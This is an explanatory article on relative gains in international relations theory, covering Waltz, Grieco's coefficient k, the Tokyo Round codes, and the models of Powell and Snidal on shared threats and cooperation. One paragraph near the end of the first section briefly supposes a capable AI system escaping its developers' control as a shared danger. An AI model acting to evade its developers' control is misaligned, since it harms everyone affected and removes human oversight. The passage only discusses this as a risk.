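# Relative gains and cooperation between rivals when a shared threat recedes

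## Why a state might refuse a deal that benefits it

In international relations, the problem of relative gains is why a state would refuse an agreement that leaves it better off. Suppose a trade agreement between two rival states, A and B, would add 3 units a year to A's national income and 5 to B's. A's government might reasonably refuse, even though the agreement would make A richer, because B would gain 2 units more than A every year and could spend the difference on anything, including an army.

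A state's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement, which for A is 3. Its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its partner gets, which for A is minus 2 and for B plus 2. Between two states, relative gains always sum to zero. If both states cared about nothing else, no agreement could please both of them, however much wealth it created, and even an even split of 4 and 4 would be worth no more to either than having no agreement. Real governments presumably mind both their income and the gap, in some mixture. If A counts each unit of the gap as a loss of half a unit, the agreement is still worth 2 to it and A signs. If A counts each unit of the gap as a loss of two, the agreement is worth minus 1 and A walks away. (Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this weighting into a formula.)

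A state may mind the gap because it lives under anarchy. Anarchy, in this literature, means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them, not disorder. A company that signs a contract with a larger competitor does not usually worry that the competitor will use its profits to attack it, because both are subject to courts and police. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observes that the same anarchy has produced arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces, so anarchy alone cannot explain why one agreement succeeds and another fails. For A, anarchy means that nobody will make B keep its word, and that nobody will protect A if B keeps its word, grows richer and later turns on it.

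### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the worry that B will break its word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave it its name. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

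The trade agreement can have the same structure. Suppose each state can keep the agreement or cheat on it, for instance by secretly subsidizing its exporters. The figures for cheating below are illustrative.

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | A gets 3, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 7 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 5 by cheating and only 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cheating too and loses 2 by complying. Cheating is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both therefore cheat and get 0, missing out on the 3 and the 5. Game theorists write the ordering that produces this result as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to cheat alone (5 for A), R is the reward for joint compliance (3), P is the punishment for joint cheating (0), and S is the "sucker"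 payoff for complying alone (−2).

The argument does not require comparing A's figures with B's, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about the game in general. Each player ranks only its own outcomes, so multiplying all of B's figures by a hundred would leave the dilemma, including A's temptation to cheat, unchanged. The prisoner's dilemma in its usual form therefore models states that care about absolute gains.

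States seldom deal with each other only once, and repetition can make complying more worthwhile than cheating. Suppose B will stop complying for good as soon as it catches A cheating. If A cheats, it gets 5 in the first year and nothing afterwards. If it complies, it gets 3 every year, so it is ahead by the end of the second year, with 6 against 5. Whether A prefers to comply depends on how much it values future gains. Let *d* be the value today of one unit due in a year's time, discounted for both impatience and the chance that dealings will end. Complying for ever is then worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating at once is worth 5, so A does at least as well by complying if *d* is at least 0.4. B needs a *d* of only about 0.29, because what it gets from complying is larger relative to what it would get from cheating. Tit-for-tat, a gentler strategy studied by the political scientist Robert Axelrod,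 can also sustain cooperation. A player answers cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating, so each side's conduct now affects how the other will treat it later.

Oye gives little weight in world politics to the well-known objection that if both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to comply in it, or therefore in any earlier round. Governments do not generally know when their last dealing will come. He takes other obstacles more seriously. A state cannot punish cheating it cannot see, and governments may fail to detect each other's violations of arms control agreements. Sometimes the parties disagree about what counts as cheating, as when the United States and the European Community disputed whether certain domestic policies amounted to indirect export subsidies. Domestic resistance may also prevent a government from retaliating or resuming cooperation. Arms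 suppliers, for example, tend to fight the cancellation of a weapon even when the cancellation answers a rival's own cut.

A repeated game also requires each round to start under roughly the same conditions as the last. Yearly military budgets come close to meeting this requirement. A surprise attack does not, at least when the attacker has the advantage, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards, and a victim that has been eliminated cannot punish the attacker in the next round. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, an essay by a university teacher, argues that once one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

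### Cheating and unequal gains

Even if a perfect inspector and a court that B could not defy guaranteed that B kept the agreement, A would still gain 3 units a year and B would still gain 5. After ten years, B would have gained 20 units more than A. If A refused the deal even on these terms, it must fear the results of the agreement itself rather than cheating.

The two fears are easy to confuse because successful cheating also opens a gap. In the table, when B cheats alone, it comes out 9 units ahead. But the fears call for different remedies, as the extreme case of an A that cares only about the gap shows. For that A, joint compliance is worth −2, joint cheating 0, cheating alone 7, and complying alone −9, so it would rather both sides cheat than both comply. Oye calls this kind of situation Deadlock: at least one party prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no common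 interest for a strategy to secure.

Repeating the game does not help here. In the repeated game, A kept to the deal because breaking it would bring a return to joint cheating, which yields 0 a year, but an A that cares about the gap would welcome that return. A longer future makes the problem worse because the gap grows by 2 every year. Inspectors would not help either. A different division might. B could hand over 1 unit a year or give ground on another issue, and a government that cares about both its income and the gap would then have good reason to sign.

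Refusals made for different reasons look much alike from the outside, which makes the subject hard to test. Oye cites a warning from another theorist, Harrison Wagner, that an observer who sees conflict should first suspect that the parties had no common interest, and only then ask why they failed to realise one. A more ordinary explanation is haggling. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* argues that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but also makes the terms worth fighting over, because the parties will live with them for a long time. A may reject a deal that gives it 3 and B 5 because it hopes to get 4 each, without considering what B might do with the money. Refusing an unequal offer is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a state cares about relative gains.

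The essay on absolute and relative gains goes further and argues that all gains are relative when seen as bargaining, because two states dividing a dollar cannot both have more of it. Its example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. The essay counts this as a relative loss for India, which kept less than it wanted, and treats any goodwill that followed as a dividend rather than a gain from the division. This is right about a fixed sum but fits the trade agreement less well, because those 8 units exist only if both sides sign. The essay also measures India's loss against what India wanted, whereas the dispute over relative gains is about how much a state gets compared with its partner, and a state that gets less than it wanted may still get more than its partner.

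### What a common enemy changes

So far A and B have been alone. If a third state, C, is strong enough to conquer either of them separately, A and B face a shared threat, meaning a danger to two or more states at once. The danger may be a common enemy, such as C, or a hazard that belongs to no state, such as a powerful AI system that nobody controls.

Once C arrives, A has more to lose by refusing the deal. Lieshout (1992) argues in *Neo-institutional realism* that a state should measure its possible gains and losses from the position it can expect without the agreement. A state will join an alliance that saves it from certain destruction, even if it hates the prospect of its ally gaining far more. Suppose that A would lose 50 units if C defeated it, and that the trade agreement is one of B's conditions for helping. A gap of 2 matters little compared with a loss of 50. By the same reasoning,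 a state will refuse a deal that favours it over its partner if it would do better with no deal.

C's presence also changes how B's gain affects A. If B spends its extra income on soldiers who face C, those soldiers make A safer, so A in effect receives part of B's gain of 5.

If C then collapses, A loses only the 3 units it would have earned if it refuses the agreement. The terms haven't changed, but B's soldiers no longer have to face C, and A has to consider whether B might use them against it. The central hypothesis about relative gains and shared threats is that a state benefits partly from its partner's gains while they face a common enemy, but may see the same gains as a rival's advantage when the threat fades.

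The hypothesis is plausible, but the collapse of cooperation after a threat has passed wouldn't prove it, because the loss of a common enemy can also revive the fear of cheating. Oye, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, notes that a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a Stag Hunt, where cooperation is easier, when the rewards of joint cooperation rise relative to the rewards of exploiting a partner. In a Stag Hunt, every hunter likes a shared stag best and chases a rabbit only for fear that the others will. A common enemy could plausibly cause this change, and its departure could undo it. Two former allies might then fall out over compliance while caring very little about who gains more.

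Rivalry between allies can also begin before the common threat recedes. Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, model enemies who ally against a common threat while distrusting each other. In their model, rivalry inside the alliance leads the partners to commit more resources to the fight in advance and to free ride less, which raises their chance of winning, though instability in the alliance hurts its weaker members more. This suggests that allies can distrust each other and still cooperate effectively while the threat lasts. A government that expects C to fall may also start assessing B's military strength some years beforehand.

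The most serious doubt about the hypothesis is whether B could one day use its lead against A, because the lead threatens A only if B could. If war between A and B would be unthinkable, or merely ruinous, even after C is gone, A can accept a deal that gives B 5 and A 3. Relative gains would then matter no more than before, and perhaps less. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a model in which the cost of fighting determines whether relative gains matter. The essay on absolute and relative gains concludes from his work that a theory should explain how much a state minds relative gains rather than assume it. On this view, the effect of the enemy's disappearance depends on what the former partners then have to fear from each other.

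The question arises for artificial intelligence because AI may create both a common danger and a contest for power. The danger is that developers fail at alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what they intend. A sufficiently capable system that escaped its developers' control could harm their rivals as well as themselves, so all of them have a reason for restraint, which means deliberately developing the technology more slowly, or not at all, by agreement or alone. But a lead in AI may also bring economic and military power, so each side has reason to ask whether the other is secretly continuing development, and who would benefit more from a pause that everyone honoured. The end of the danger may also be harder to recognise than it was for A and B, who could both see when an enemy state collapsed. A developer that believes it has solved alignment may conclude that the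 danger has passed while its rival still thinks it grave, and the developer may be wrong.

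## Grieco's challenge to the theory of cooperation, 1979 to 1990

State A refused the trade agreement because B could spend its larger gain on an army. Kenneth Waltz gave the same reason in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The book founded neorealism, the theory that anarchy makes states guard their security and therefore their position relative to others. Waltz wrote that insecure states with a chance to gain together have to ask "Who will gain more?" before they ask whether both will gain. If the gain splits two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Even when both would gain a lot, they will not cooperate so long as each fears what the other will do with its new strength.

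Waltz limited his claim about relative gains to states that feel insecure. He did not say how insecure a state must feel, or how unequal the gains must be, before it rejects a profitable deal. He wanted to explain broad patterns, such as the tendency of states to balance against a strong power, not to predict what would happen to particular agreements.

### Cooperation among egoists

In the early 1980s two other American political scientists, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, argued that self-interested states could cooperate without a world government. For *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod invited game theorists and other volunteers to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Fourteen programs entered his first tournament and 62 his second, and tit-for-tat, among the simplest of them, won both. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its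 opponent, because it never cheats first. It won on total points because it drew most opponents into long runs of cooperation, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. One of Axelrod's lessons was that players should not be envious. They should compare their scores with what someone else could have achieved in the same position, not with their partner's score.

A state that shares Waltz's fears cannot safely follow that advice. In the tournaments, a program could not use a lead over its opponent to attack it. The game differs from world politics in other ways too. Kim (2007), in *Cooperation and Game Theory in International Relations*, is sympathetic to Axelrod's approach but grants that a true prisoner's dilemma is probably uncommon between states, though many situations resemble one.

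Keohane applied similar reasoning to the world economy in *After Hegemony* (1984). Realists expected open trade to erode as the United States lost the dominance it had enjoyed after 1945. Keohane replied that international institutions could sustain cooperation by giving governments information about one another's conduct, making new agreements easier to negotiate and making a reputation for cheating harmful. This is the core of neoliberal institutionalism, the theory that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy when institutions make cheating visible and damaging to the cheater. Keohane deliberately started from premises close to the realists' own to show that their "pessimism about welfare-increasing cooperation is exaggerated", a line Grieco quotes in the notes to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. But he modelled states as rational egoists, which neither gain nor lose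 satisfaction merely because another state does well or badly.

In their 1985 article *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane argued that cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests overlap, how much they value the future, and how many of them there are. Cheaters are harder to identify in a large group, and harder to punish without hurting the other members. Institutions can help with both tasks. Axelrod and Keohane also wrote that cheating and deception are "endemic" in world politics, which Lieshout thinks is an exaggeration. He argues that a state that wants partners in future has reason to protect its credibility, and he cites the realist Hans Morgenthau's remark that states have scrupulously observed international law in most instances. If Lieshout is right, fear of cheating can explain only some of the agreements that states refuse.

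### The coefficient k

Joseph Grieco, another American political scientist, thought the neoliberals had concentrated on the lesser problem. They dealt with the lack of anyone to enforce promises but neglected the lack of anyone to protect states, which in Grieco's view is why a state can't be indifferent to what its partner gains. He called states "defensive positionalists". Their first aim in any relationship, he held, is to prevent others from improving their relative capabilities, because security ultimately depends on those capabilities. They are "defensive" because they want to avoid falling behind rather than get as far ahead as they can. Grieco concluded that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit a cooperative arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large.

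He expressed the idea in a formula for the value, or utility, that a state puts on an agreement:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and W − V is the gap in the partner's favor. The sensitivity coefficient, k, measures how much the state minds each unit of that gap. When k is zero, U = V, and the state is the egoist that neoliberals assume.

For A in the trade agreement, V is 3 and W is 5, so U = 3 − 2k. Refusal is worth 0, so A signs at k = 0.5 (U = 2) and refuses at k = 2 (U = −1), as before. A is indifferent at k = 1.5, where U = 0. More generally, the state that gains less switches from signing to refusing at k = V/(W − V), its own gain divided by the gap, so it tolerates more inequality when the deal is worth more to it. B, which gains more, values the agreement at 5 + 2k and signs whatever its k.

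The agreement could therefore end if the terms shifted in B's favour, or if A's k rose while the terms stayed the same. If A's k is 0.5 while an enemy threatens both states, and rises to 2 after the enemy collapses, A will abandon an agreement that still gives it 3 units a year and that B has honoured throughout.

Grieco argued that k is higher when the partner is a long-term adversary than when it is a long-time ally, higher in security matters than in economic ones, and higher for a state whose relative power has been declining. It also depends on how easily the partner can turn its gains into capabilities and how far it can use those capabilities in other areas, so a gain in jet engines should worry a rival more than an equal gain in cut flowers. In his account, k is lowest in what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a pluralistic security community, a group of states that have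 stopped expecting to fight one another, and highest in relationships close to a state of war.

In 1988 Grieco held that k, a state's concern about its partner's larger gain, stays above zero even between allies. In a 1990 book on the same subject, he wrote that k is likely to be positive among allies "except in the face of clear, immediate threats". Lieshout quotes this new wording and treats it as a retreat into vagueness. It is vague, because Grieco did not say how clear or immediate the threat must be, but it also implies that a sufficiently clear and immediate shared threat can remove the concern, and that the concern should return as the threat recedes.

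### What k does to the prisoner's dilemma

Grieco also added k to the neoliberals' favourite game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the illustrative trade agreement, A's value for each of the four outcomes now includes k times the gap between its payoff and B's. If A alone cheats, for instance, it gets 5 and B loses 2, so A values the outcome at 5 + 7k.

| A's k | A cheats alone | Both comply | Both cheat | A complies alone | Weight on next year's gains (*d*) that A needs in order to comply |
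|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 2 | 0 | −6.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 | −11 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 15.5 | 0 | 0 | −15.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | −1 | 0 | −20 | none is enough |

As long as k is below 1.5, A prefers joint compliance to joint cheating, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a harsher one. Cheating alone is more tempting because it puts A ahead of B, and complying alone is more painful because it puts A behind. The last column assumes that B answers any breach by never complying again. The weight that A needs rises from 0.40 to 0.92 at k = 1, a level that a government worried about the next election or war might well not reach. Above k = 1.5 the game becomes Deadlock, which Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of unsigned study notes on Grieco's book, calls "Amended Deadlock".

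The middle rows complicate the distinction between fear of cheating and fear of unequal gains. Suppose a threat recedes and A's k rises from 0.5 to 1. The agreement is still worth having, but it may now break down over compliance, because A has more to gain from cheating and more to fear from its rival's cheating. Inspectors could save the agreement at k = 1 but not at k = 2.

### The Tokyo Round codes

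In *Cooperation among Nations*, first published in 1990, Grieco (2018) tested the argument on trade between the United States and the European Community. Earlier negotiations had reduced tariffs, and governments had turned to other ways of keeping imports out (non-tariff barriers), such as product standards that foreign firms find hard to meet. In the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979, governments agreed on six codes of conduct to restrain these barriers.

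Grieco chose a case that favoured his opponents. The Americans and the Europeans were allies against the Soviet Union, most of the governments concerned were rich democracies, the codes dealt with trade, and each code had a committee that met repeatedly. If concern about relative gains hindered cooperation here, it ought to hinder it more between adversaries. Grieco followed the codes from 1980 to 1987, with one chapter on whether governments complied and settled their disputes, and another on whether they made further rules. Knowt gives his ratings, with the code on subsidies split into its two halves.

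| Code | What it governed | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation | How officials price goods in order to charge duty | High |
| Import licensing | Permits that importers must obtain | High |
| Subsidies code: countervailing measures | Extra duties that offset a foreign subsidy | High |
| Technical barriers | Product standards, testing and certification | Intermediate |
| Anti-dumping | Duties on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices | Intermediate |
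| Government procurement | Foreign firms' access to public contracts | Intermediate |
| Subsidies code: subsidies | The subsidies themselves | Low |

Grieco explained the differences in the Community's cooperation with the United States by what it expected the Americans to gain. The Community cooperated well on customs valuation, anti-dumping and countervailing duties, where the division of gains satisfied it. It held back on technical barriers, procurement and subsidies, where it thought the Americans would gain more.

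The code on technical barriers was meant to stop governments from using standards to impede trade and to secure equal treatment for all parties, according to a World Bank summary of the round. The two sides disagreed about whether it covered rules on how a product is made, as distinct from rules on its characteristics, and about accepting each other's test results. The Community interpreted its obligations as narrowly as it could. According to Grieco, it believed the code suited the American system, in which federal agencies and private bodies both set standards, better than Europe's more centralized, government-run system.

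One quarrel over the procurement code concerned value-added tax. The code applied only to contracts above a certain value, so it mattered whether the tax counted towards that value. If the threshold were 100, foreign firms could bid on a contract worth 90 before tax where the tax was 20 per cent, bringing the total to 108, but not where it was 5 per cent, bringing the total to 94.5. Counting the tax would have opened up more contracts in the Community's high-tax countries than in its low-tax ones, and the Community refused to count it. It also resisted extending the code to state-owned enterprises. Europe had many of these and the United States few, so American exporters would have gained much more than European exporters.

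The Community blocked both greater openness about government subsidies and tighter discipline on those for agriculture. It saw the matter as zero-sum, believing that any American gain would reduce European farmers' incomes and export earnings.

The trouble over anti-dumping had a different cause. The code left a loophole for governments that ran "basic-price" systems, under which they set a reference price and acted against imports priced below it. A proposed agreement would have closed the loophole to newcomers while letting the United States and the Community keep their existing systems. Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked it because they preferred weak discipline for everyone to a permanent privilege for the two largest traders.

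Grieco then compared the record with what neoliberals should have expected. Frequent dealings should have helped, but the busiest committees, on subsidies and procurement, were among the least successful. Small groups should have done better, but the procurement code had the fewest members and only a mixed record. The number of advanced democracies in a code did not explain its success either, since as many belonged to the subsidies code as to the customs valuation code. The strongest evidence against a theory of absolute gains was that the Community resisted going further with the codes on procurement and technical barriers, even though it received more contracts and more information than it gave.

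This evidence shows that governments closely tracked who gained what, but it is weaker proof that they minded the gap for its own sake. The subsidies code, the clearest failure, fits the egoist theory well. If American gains were direct European losses, the Community faced an absolute loss, and even a state that cared nothing about American gains would have refused. The tax quarrel was about fairness among the Community's own members, and the refusal over state-owned enterprises could have been ordinary bargaining. If the Community was receiving more than it gave under the existing codes, the measured gap ran in its favour, so Grieco's explanation has to rest on what the Community feared from deeper codes.

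The comparison of committees also has a problem, because quarrels among members may be the reason a committee meets often. The anti-dumping case is better evidence. Canada, Australia and Argentina rejected a rule that would have restrained others as well as themselves, apparently because the restraints were unequal. However, they too would have given up a freedom they might later have wanted.

### Early objections

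Lieshout accepted the realist premises but thought that Grieco had drawn the wrong conclusions from them. He insisted that states measure their gains from what they would have without a deal, and he also found that Grieco's formula conflicted with his verbal rule. In his example, a deal brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. Under the verbal rule of 1988, the first state refuses because its partner gains more. But if the coefficient k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts. The coefficient was meant to show why cooperation is hard, but it makes cooperation easier than the verbal rule alone would suggest. Grieco's 1990 wording partly resolves the conflict, since a state now refuses only if the gaps "substantially favor partners".

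The formula also fits badly with the word "defensive", because it weights a lead as a benefit just as heavily as it weights a deficit as a loss. Suppose a state with k = 2 is considering a policy that would make it lose 1 unit and its partner lose 2. Under the formula, the policy is worth −1 + 2, or 1, to the state, so the state should adopt it even though both sides would end up worse off. A state eager to get ahead would behave this way, but Grieco's states are supposed to be anxious only about falling behind.

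In Lieshout's formula, a state weights its own gain by λ and the difference between its gain and its partner's by 1 − λ. Apart from his treatment of probability and time, this is Grieco's formula on another scale, with k equal to (1 − λ)/λ, so A's switching point of k = 1.5 becomes λ = 0.4. Lieshout adds an explanation of what determines λ. He expects states to be most sensitive to gaps when they are close together and nearly equal in power, because a small gain could then tip the balance, and less sensitive when one is far stronger. He also expects sensitivity to fall as states specialize and commit resources they cannot recover to a shared institution they regard as legitimate. This is a reason to doubt that the end of a common threat must revive concern about relative gains, since two allies that have divided production between them for decades may have too much invested in the arrangement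 to start worrying about each other's gains.

Side payments raise a further difficulty, because B can often win A's consent with less than the full unit that would equalize their gains. Suppose that A's k is 2 and that B offers A *s* units a year. A now gets 3 + *s*, the gap shrinks to 2 − 2*s*, and the agreement is worth −1 + 5*s* to A. A fifth of a unit makes A indifferent, and anything more wins its consent. The payment never has to exceed 1 unit, however large A's k is. By Grieco's formula, then, unequal gains should not defeat a deal that creates wealth if the parties can divide that wealth as they please.

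Grieco accepted that side payments work. Knowt gives his example of the European Monetary System, which linked its members' currencies around the German mark and which Ireland and Italy received subsidies to join. But the parties must first be able to measure what each is gaining, and he proposed research on the "politics of metrics", the way states settle on such measures. This is hard in cases like the Tokyo Round codes, where nobody could easily have said what a rule on accepting foreign test results was worth to either side, or how much compensation would have made up for it.

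He also argued that agreements should balance firm commitments with ways out, such as escape clauses and the right to renegotiate. A state may sign terms it finds tolerable today if it knows it can leave when the gap becomes dangerous. Such provisions would be particularly useful to allies who expect their common enemy to weaken, since each could sign without guessing how much it will later mind the other's gains. However, a partner who can leave easily is also harder to rely on.

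The most basic criticism of Grieco was that he assumed k without explaining it. His list shows whether k should rise or fall but gives no way to work out its size. An observer can therefore always explain a refusal by supposing that k was high and an acceptance by supposing that it was low. The Tokyo Round study could not settle the matter because it followed the same two allies through eight years of the Cold War. The Soviet threat lasted throughout, so the main difference between codes was the size of the expected gap. If Grieco read the evidence correctly, a shared enemy did not stop allies from worrying about each other's gains, but he had no case in which the enemy disappeared. Powell soon tried to derive the concern with relative gains from the cost of using force, and Grieco himself turned to the Maastricht treaty, which Western European governments negotiated as the Soviet Union was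 collapsing.

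## When a relative loss becomes dangerous: the models of 1991 to 2003

Grieco listed circumstances that raise or lower k, his measure of how much a state minds its partner's larger gain, but he gave no way to calculate it. In 1991 the *American Political Science Review* published two models that helped to explain why this concern should be stronger in some situations than in others. Powell worked out when a partner's lead can hurt a state that cares only about its own income. Duncan Snidal, of the University of Chicago, worked out how much that lead matters to a state that has other rivals to keep up with. The departure of a common enemy can change both results, because the former partners may then lose less by fighting each other and each has one fewer rival.

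### The cost of force

The states in Powell's model want only absolute gains, as Keohane's do, but Powell adds the option of using force. The states first decide whether to cooperate, and their gains from cooperating affect how strong each becomes. Either may then attack the other. The state that gained more has the better odds, but fighting is costly, so it attacks only if it expects to do better by war than by peace. A partner that foresees an attack turns the deal down, however much it would have gained in peace. If fighting is too costly to be worthwhile, the unequal gains do no harm and both states cooperate.

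The figures in this example are illustrative, not Powell's. States A and B each produce 100 units a year. A deal would raise B's output to 110 and A's to 101. Each state's chance of winning a war is proportional to the square of its output. The winner takes both states' output, and each side loses c by fighting, whether it wins or not. Without the deal, each state would have an even chance of winning 200, so a war would be worth 100 − c to each. Each already has 100, so neither attacks.

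With the deal, B's chance of winning is 110²/(110² + 101²), or about 54 per cent, and the prize is 211. B expects about 114.5 − c from attacking and 110 from peace, so it attacks if c is below about 4.5. A would then expect about 96.5 − c, which is less than the 100 it has without the deal.

| Cost of war to each side (c) | What B expects from attacking | What B does if A signs | What A gets if it signs | What A does |
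|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112.5 | Attacks | 94.5 | Refuses |
| 4 | 110.5 | Attacks | 92.5 | Refuses |
| 5 | 109.5 | Keeps the peace | 101 | Signs |
| 20 | 94.5 | Keeps the peace | 101 | Signs |

A wants more output in every row, and its aversion to the gap comes from its situation. A turns down an extra unit of output when c is 4 and accepts it when c is 5, so an outsider might wrongly conclude that it had stopped minding B's success.

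Neither state cares about the gap for its own sake, but the gap determines whether war is profitable. If B produces x and A produces y, B gains xy(x − y)/(x² + y²) by attacking, before subtracting the cost of the war. When the two states are close in size, this is about half the gap, so a gap of 9 makes an attack profitable if the war costs less than about 4.5.

B's incentive to attack depends on how steeply extra output raises its chance of winning. If that chance were proportional to output rather than to its square, B would expect 110 from a war before costs, the same as in peace, so it would never gain by attacking, however large the gap in output. If the chance were proportional to the cube of output, B would attack whenever war cost it less than about 8.9. A therefore has more to fear from B's growth when a modest advantage in resources is enough to win wars than when defenders can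 usually hold out against a richer enemy.

In the example, a shared threat raises c, the cost of fighting. Suppose a war between A and B would in itself cost each of them 3, and that while C threatens both, each would also lose 30 to C because the war had weakened it. The cost of fighting is then 33, and A can safely sign. Once C has collapsed, the cost falls to 3 and A refuses the same terms, although its preferences have not changed. If A and B had nuclear weapons that put the cost of war at 500 with or without C, the collapse would not change A's decision. On this account, cooperation between former partners depends on whether force between them becomes a realistic option once the enemy has gone.

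An agreement that is safe while C lasts can also create a gap in output that becomes dangerous once C is gone. If each year of the agreement adds another 10 to B's output and another 1 to A's, then after five years B produces 150 and A 105, and B would gain from attacking A at any cost below about 21. C's presence still protects A, but only while C lasts. If A left the agreement after C fell, the gap would stop growing but would not close. If A expects C to fall within five years, it therefore has a reason to refuse the agreement now, while the alliance is still intact.

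A will seldom know what a war would cost B. Suppose A thinks the cost is probably prohibitive but could be as low as 4. If A signs, it gets 101 in the first case and about 92.5 in the second, so it should sign if it puts the chance of the second below about 12 per cent. *Dueling Realisms* (Brooks, 1997) divides realist theory by whether states respond to the mere possibility of conflict, as in Waltz's neorealism, or to its probability. A state that guards against every possibility would refuse this deal if there were any chance of the lower cost, whether or not C was present, so the end of the common threat should hardly matter to it. The hypothesis that relative gains matter more as a threat recedes makes better sense for states that judge probabilities.

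Trade can make war less attractive. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, study two countries that have competing claims to a resource, arm themselves, and then choose between war and a settlement. War in their model rules out trade and may destroy part of what the countries are fighting over, but it also secures the victor's gains and ends the need to pay for arms. The loss of trade would be enough to preserve the deal between A and B. If a war ended their trade, the winner would take 200 instead of 211, and B would expect only about 108.5 from attacking, less than the 110 it has in peace, even if fighting cost nothing. The saving on arms, however, makes war more attractive. If peace obliged B to spend 5 a year on forces that victory would make unnecessary, peace would be worth only 105 to B, and it would attack at any cost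 below about 3.5. Former allies who start arming against each other when their enemy falls could therefore lose the protection against war that trade had given them.

As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains, Powell drew a lesson about method by comparing the dispute with how economists study firms. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit whether it is a monopolist or one of a thousand competitors, and they attribute differences in its conduct to its circumstances. Realists and neoliberals had instead held circumstances fixed and assumed that states wanted different things, so they were arguing about assumptions that no observation of behaviour could settle. According to the same essay, Powell added in a later review of the debate that both sides had mistaken effects for causes.

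The notes to that review, *Anarchy in international relations theory* (Powell 1994), suggest how the mistake arose. Powell separates a state's preferences over outcomes from its preferences over actions. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the distinction makes no difference, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a theory of what players want also predicts what they will do. The distinction matters in the example of A and B because A's preference between signing and refusing depends on what it expects B to do next, even though its preference over outcomes never changes.

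Powell also remarks that Grieco's formula might serve as a "reduced form", a shorthand for the results of a fuller model. He doubts that Grieco saw it that way, because Grieco seemed to hold that every state's utility must include a term for relative gains, which isn't true of every model. An analyst can estimate k from the years of alliance and apply it afterwards if k is a lasting trait of a government. But if k is shorthand for the cost of war and the odds of winning, that estimate will become unreliable as soon as the enemy's collapse changes either of them.

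### The number of rivals

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) discussed why states might seek relative gains and then asked how far this would obstruct cooperation. He found that it obstructs cooperation between two states, but less so when more than two compete. He concluded that relative gains cannot support the realists' general case against cooperation, though they may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

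Another illustrative example shows why the number of states matters. Suppose a state gives weight r to the difference between its own gain and the average gain of all the other states, and weight 1 − r to its own gain. Two states out of n sign a deal that brings each of them 3, while the rest gain nothing. The average gain of the others is 3/(n − 1), so the deal is worth 3 − 3r/(n − 1) to each partner. The table shows this value for states that care only about their relative position (r = 1), alongside the value to A of the earlier trade agreement, in which A gained 3 and B gained 5.

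| Number of states (n) | Value of a deal that gives each partner 3 | Value to A of a deal that gives A 3 and B 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.44 |

If a state compares its gain with every other state's, its partner's gain has full weight when there are two states but only a quarter of the weight when there are five. The unequal deal leaves A 2 behind B but 3 ahead of every other state, so A will sign once a third state enters the comparison, even if A cares only about its relative position.

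A state with many rivals also loses ground if it stands aside while they cooperate. Suppose four of five states pair off and each gains 3. The fifth has lost no income, but its rivals have gained 3 on average, so at r = 1 its position is worth −3. A state that cares about its rank then has a strong motive to find a partner, which is nearly the opposite of what Grieco expected.

Snidal found that relative gains matter less if the situation would not be a prisoner's dilemma for states that cared only about absolute gains. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two states might get 5 each by hunting the stag together. A state that chases a rabbit gets 2 whatever the other does, and a state that waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If these are the only two states in the world, joint hunting is worth 5 − 5r to each, where r is the weight it puts on relative gains, and deserting a partner who waits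 is worth 2. When r is below 0.6, each state is still willing to hunt if the other will. Above 0.6, each would rather desert, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This is part of what Snidal meant when he said that relative gains help to justify treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. With a third state in the world, joint hunting is worth 5 − 2.5r. This is never less than 2.5, so each partner prefers hunting together to deserting, however much it cares about relative gains.

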